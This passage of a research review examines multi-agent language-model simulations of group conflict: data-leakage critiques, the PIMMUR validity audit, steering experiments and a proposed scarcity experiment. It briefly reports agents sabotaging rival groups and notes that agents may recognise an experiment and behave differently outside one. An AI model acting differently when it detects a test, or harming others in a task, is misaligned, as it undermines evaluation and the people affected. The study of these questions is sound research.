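Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that agents could produce a shared convention from what they already know, and that the result would look the same as if they had discovered it. Their example is a game in which pairs of agents earn points for choosing the same word. They showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the rules resembled a known theory. Most models recognised a coordination game and knew that repeating a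 successful choice is a good strategy. Many also predicted that the population would converge.

However, a model that can name a game when asked does not necessarily think of the theory while playing, and the question itself suggested that there was something to recognise. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), by the researchers who ran the original experiment, argues that contamination is an important concern and may hinder some experiments, but does not rule out studying genuinely emergent behaviour.

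How much the objection matters depends on what a study is meant to show. Lee and colleagues argue that societies of agents deserve study in their own right, not just as simulations of people. On that view, sabotaging a rival group is still sabotage even if the agent does it because it has read about Robbers Cave. The objection is much more serious for claims about human conflict, because a model that repeats what psychologists have written adds no evidence that they were right. It also matters for predictions about agents at work, which may behave differently when nothing around them resembles an experiment.

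Agreement with human data cannot settle the question. In the hiring scenario, agents preferred attractive candidates and were less likely to interview those with a foreign accent, as studies of people have found. Abdurahman and colleagues see this as support for the realism of their town, but a model that had learned the published results would show the same biases.

Results that differ from the literature are more informative. In the meta-analysis by Riek and colleagues, realistic and symbolic threat correlated almost equally with negative attitudes, so an agent that merely followed the literature would have little reason to ignore symbolic threat whenever realistic threat was present. Chen uses similar reasoning to answer the objection that agents merely follow the literature, citing her scripted histories, which could reverse favouritism. The reversal shows that agents were not reproducing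 the standard finding on labelled groups, but they may have been reproducing another, since psychologists have also written extensively about conformity.

The scenes used to test steering contained no statements about threat that might have revealed the purpose of the experiment, yet changing the model's activations still changed its responses. This shows that the activations influence the model's behaviour, but not how the model came to associate threat with hostility. Researchers could use the same method to look for activations that mark a text as a psychology experiment, then steer the town's agents away from them. If the agents remained equally hostile, their hostility would probably not be caused by recognising the experiment.

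### Validity rules for simulated societies

A broader objection comes from *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit whose version of September 2026 covers 576 simulations from 350 papers. It proposes six rules:

- agents should differ from one another;
- they should interact with each other and not just read summaries of what others did;
- they should have lasting memories;
- prompts should not dictate the behaviour that the researchers want to observe;
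- agents should not be able to recognise the purpose of the experiment;
- claims about people need data on people for comparison, not just a theoretical model.

The audit found that 91.1% of the simulations broke at least one of the six rules and only 14 followed them all. Most followed the first three, but fewer than half followed each of the other three.

Six recent models could identify the purpose of an experiment from its instructions in 65.2% of cases. The figure was about 84% for strategic games and social dilemmas and about 62% for simulated markets. In a smaller review with older models, the overall figure was 50.8%. The problem may be growing as models improve, although the two reviews covered different studies.

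The evidence on leading prompts is less certain. The same six models judged that 50.6% of instructions steered agents too much, but the share ranged from 27% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 72% for GPT-5.6 Terra. On average, the models agreed only moderately with human judges.

A study can break a rule and still reach a correct result, so the audit also repeated five experiments with the faults corrected. In one, agents had been told to display confirmation bias when they heard fake news. Without that instruction, the share who ended up believing the news fell from 56% to 33%. Another tested whether three agents settle into stable patterns of friendship and enmity, such as two friends with a common enemy. The share of stable patterns fell from 61% to 34% when agents had to work out from conversation who liked whom. Even 61% is about what chance would produce, since 62.5% of patterns would count as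 stable if each of the three relationships were mutual and equally likely to be friendly or hostile. But in an experiment on how social networks grow, the main result still held after the corrections.

The simulated town does well on several of these rules, since its agents had different personalities, talked to each other and remembered what happened. Whether the inserted beliefs dictated the result depends on the research question. The audit gives the example of selfish agents, which are acceptable in a study of how selfish people behave but not in a study of whether people are selfish. Similarly, researchers can legitimately insert a feeling of threat to study how threatened agents behave, but doing so would predetermine the answer if the question were whether scarcity makes agents feel threatened.

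### Real scarcity and shared goals

A limited search found no experiment that varied real scarcity between groups of language-model agents or gave hostile groups a goal that neither could reach alone. The experiments on shared capacity and energy reserves discussed earlier varied scarcity, but their agents either had no groups or belonged to groups that the experimenter had programmed. The survey *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) describes many cases of competition over limited resources, but they come from games of deception, auctions and simulated markets, not from groups facing different degrees of scarcity. Lee and colleagues list conflict over limited resources among the behaviours that researchers should study.

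The table compares what is known about people and agents for each of the five predictions.

| Prediction | Finding in people | Evidence from agents | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition raises hostility | Two groups of boys became hostile during a tournament at Robbers Cave, with encouragement from staff | Abdurahman and colleagues found more hostile acts when agents believed that another group threatened them, but the groups did not compete | Untested |
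| Competition raises solidarity within the group | Solidarity grew during the tournament, although defeat could briefly weaken it | Agents that believed in a threat said they identified more with their group, but nobody tested what they would give up for it | Untested |
| A label alone produces favouritism | Schoolboys favoured their own group, but in a later experiment people with fixed payments did not | With free giving, Chen found a label effect of more than 3 points in 12 of 15 OpenAI models, but none in GPT-6 Astra or two recent Claude models | Supported for most models |
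| Contact alone does not end competitive hostility | Meals and films failed to reconcile the boys, although contact reduces ordinary prejudice | Contact preceded fewer hostile acts in the town, but the researchers did not assign it and no contest came before it | Untested |
| Shared goals reduce hostility | The boys became friendlier after solving problems together, but the researchers did not separate this from the effect of further contact | No experiment found | Untested |

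Even for the supported prediction, agents may have a different reason than people for behaving the same way. Expected repayment seems to explain much of people's favouritism, but it doesn't explain the label effect well in Chen's agents, who were told in their prompt that they would receive nothing.

An experiment on the first prediction would need real competition and a way to separate it from hardship. Suppose two groups of four agents draw on a supply of energy for several rounds, and each group can use up to 40 units per round. Researchers could compare three versions:

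| | Supply per round | Can one group take what the other needs? |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty | 80 units, shared | No |
| Competition | 50 units, shared | Yes |
| Hardship | 25 units for each group | No |

After the last round, when there was nothing left to win, each agent would receive 10 new units and could give up one unit to destroy three belonging to a member of the other group. The theory predicts the most destruction in the competition version. If agents destroyed just as much in the hardship version, scarcity would have made them hostile without any competition between the groups. The prompts should not mention feelings or threats.

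The same experiment could then test the effect of shared goals. After the competition, half of the pairs of groups would have to repair the energy supply together. In the other half, the groups would exchange the same number of messages, but each could repair its own supply for the same reward. All agents would then get another chance to destroy units. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation would require about 64 pairs of groups per condition, compared with the ten runs per condition in the simulated town.
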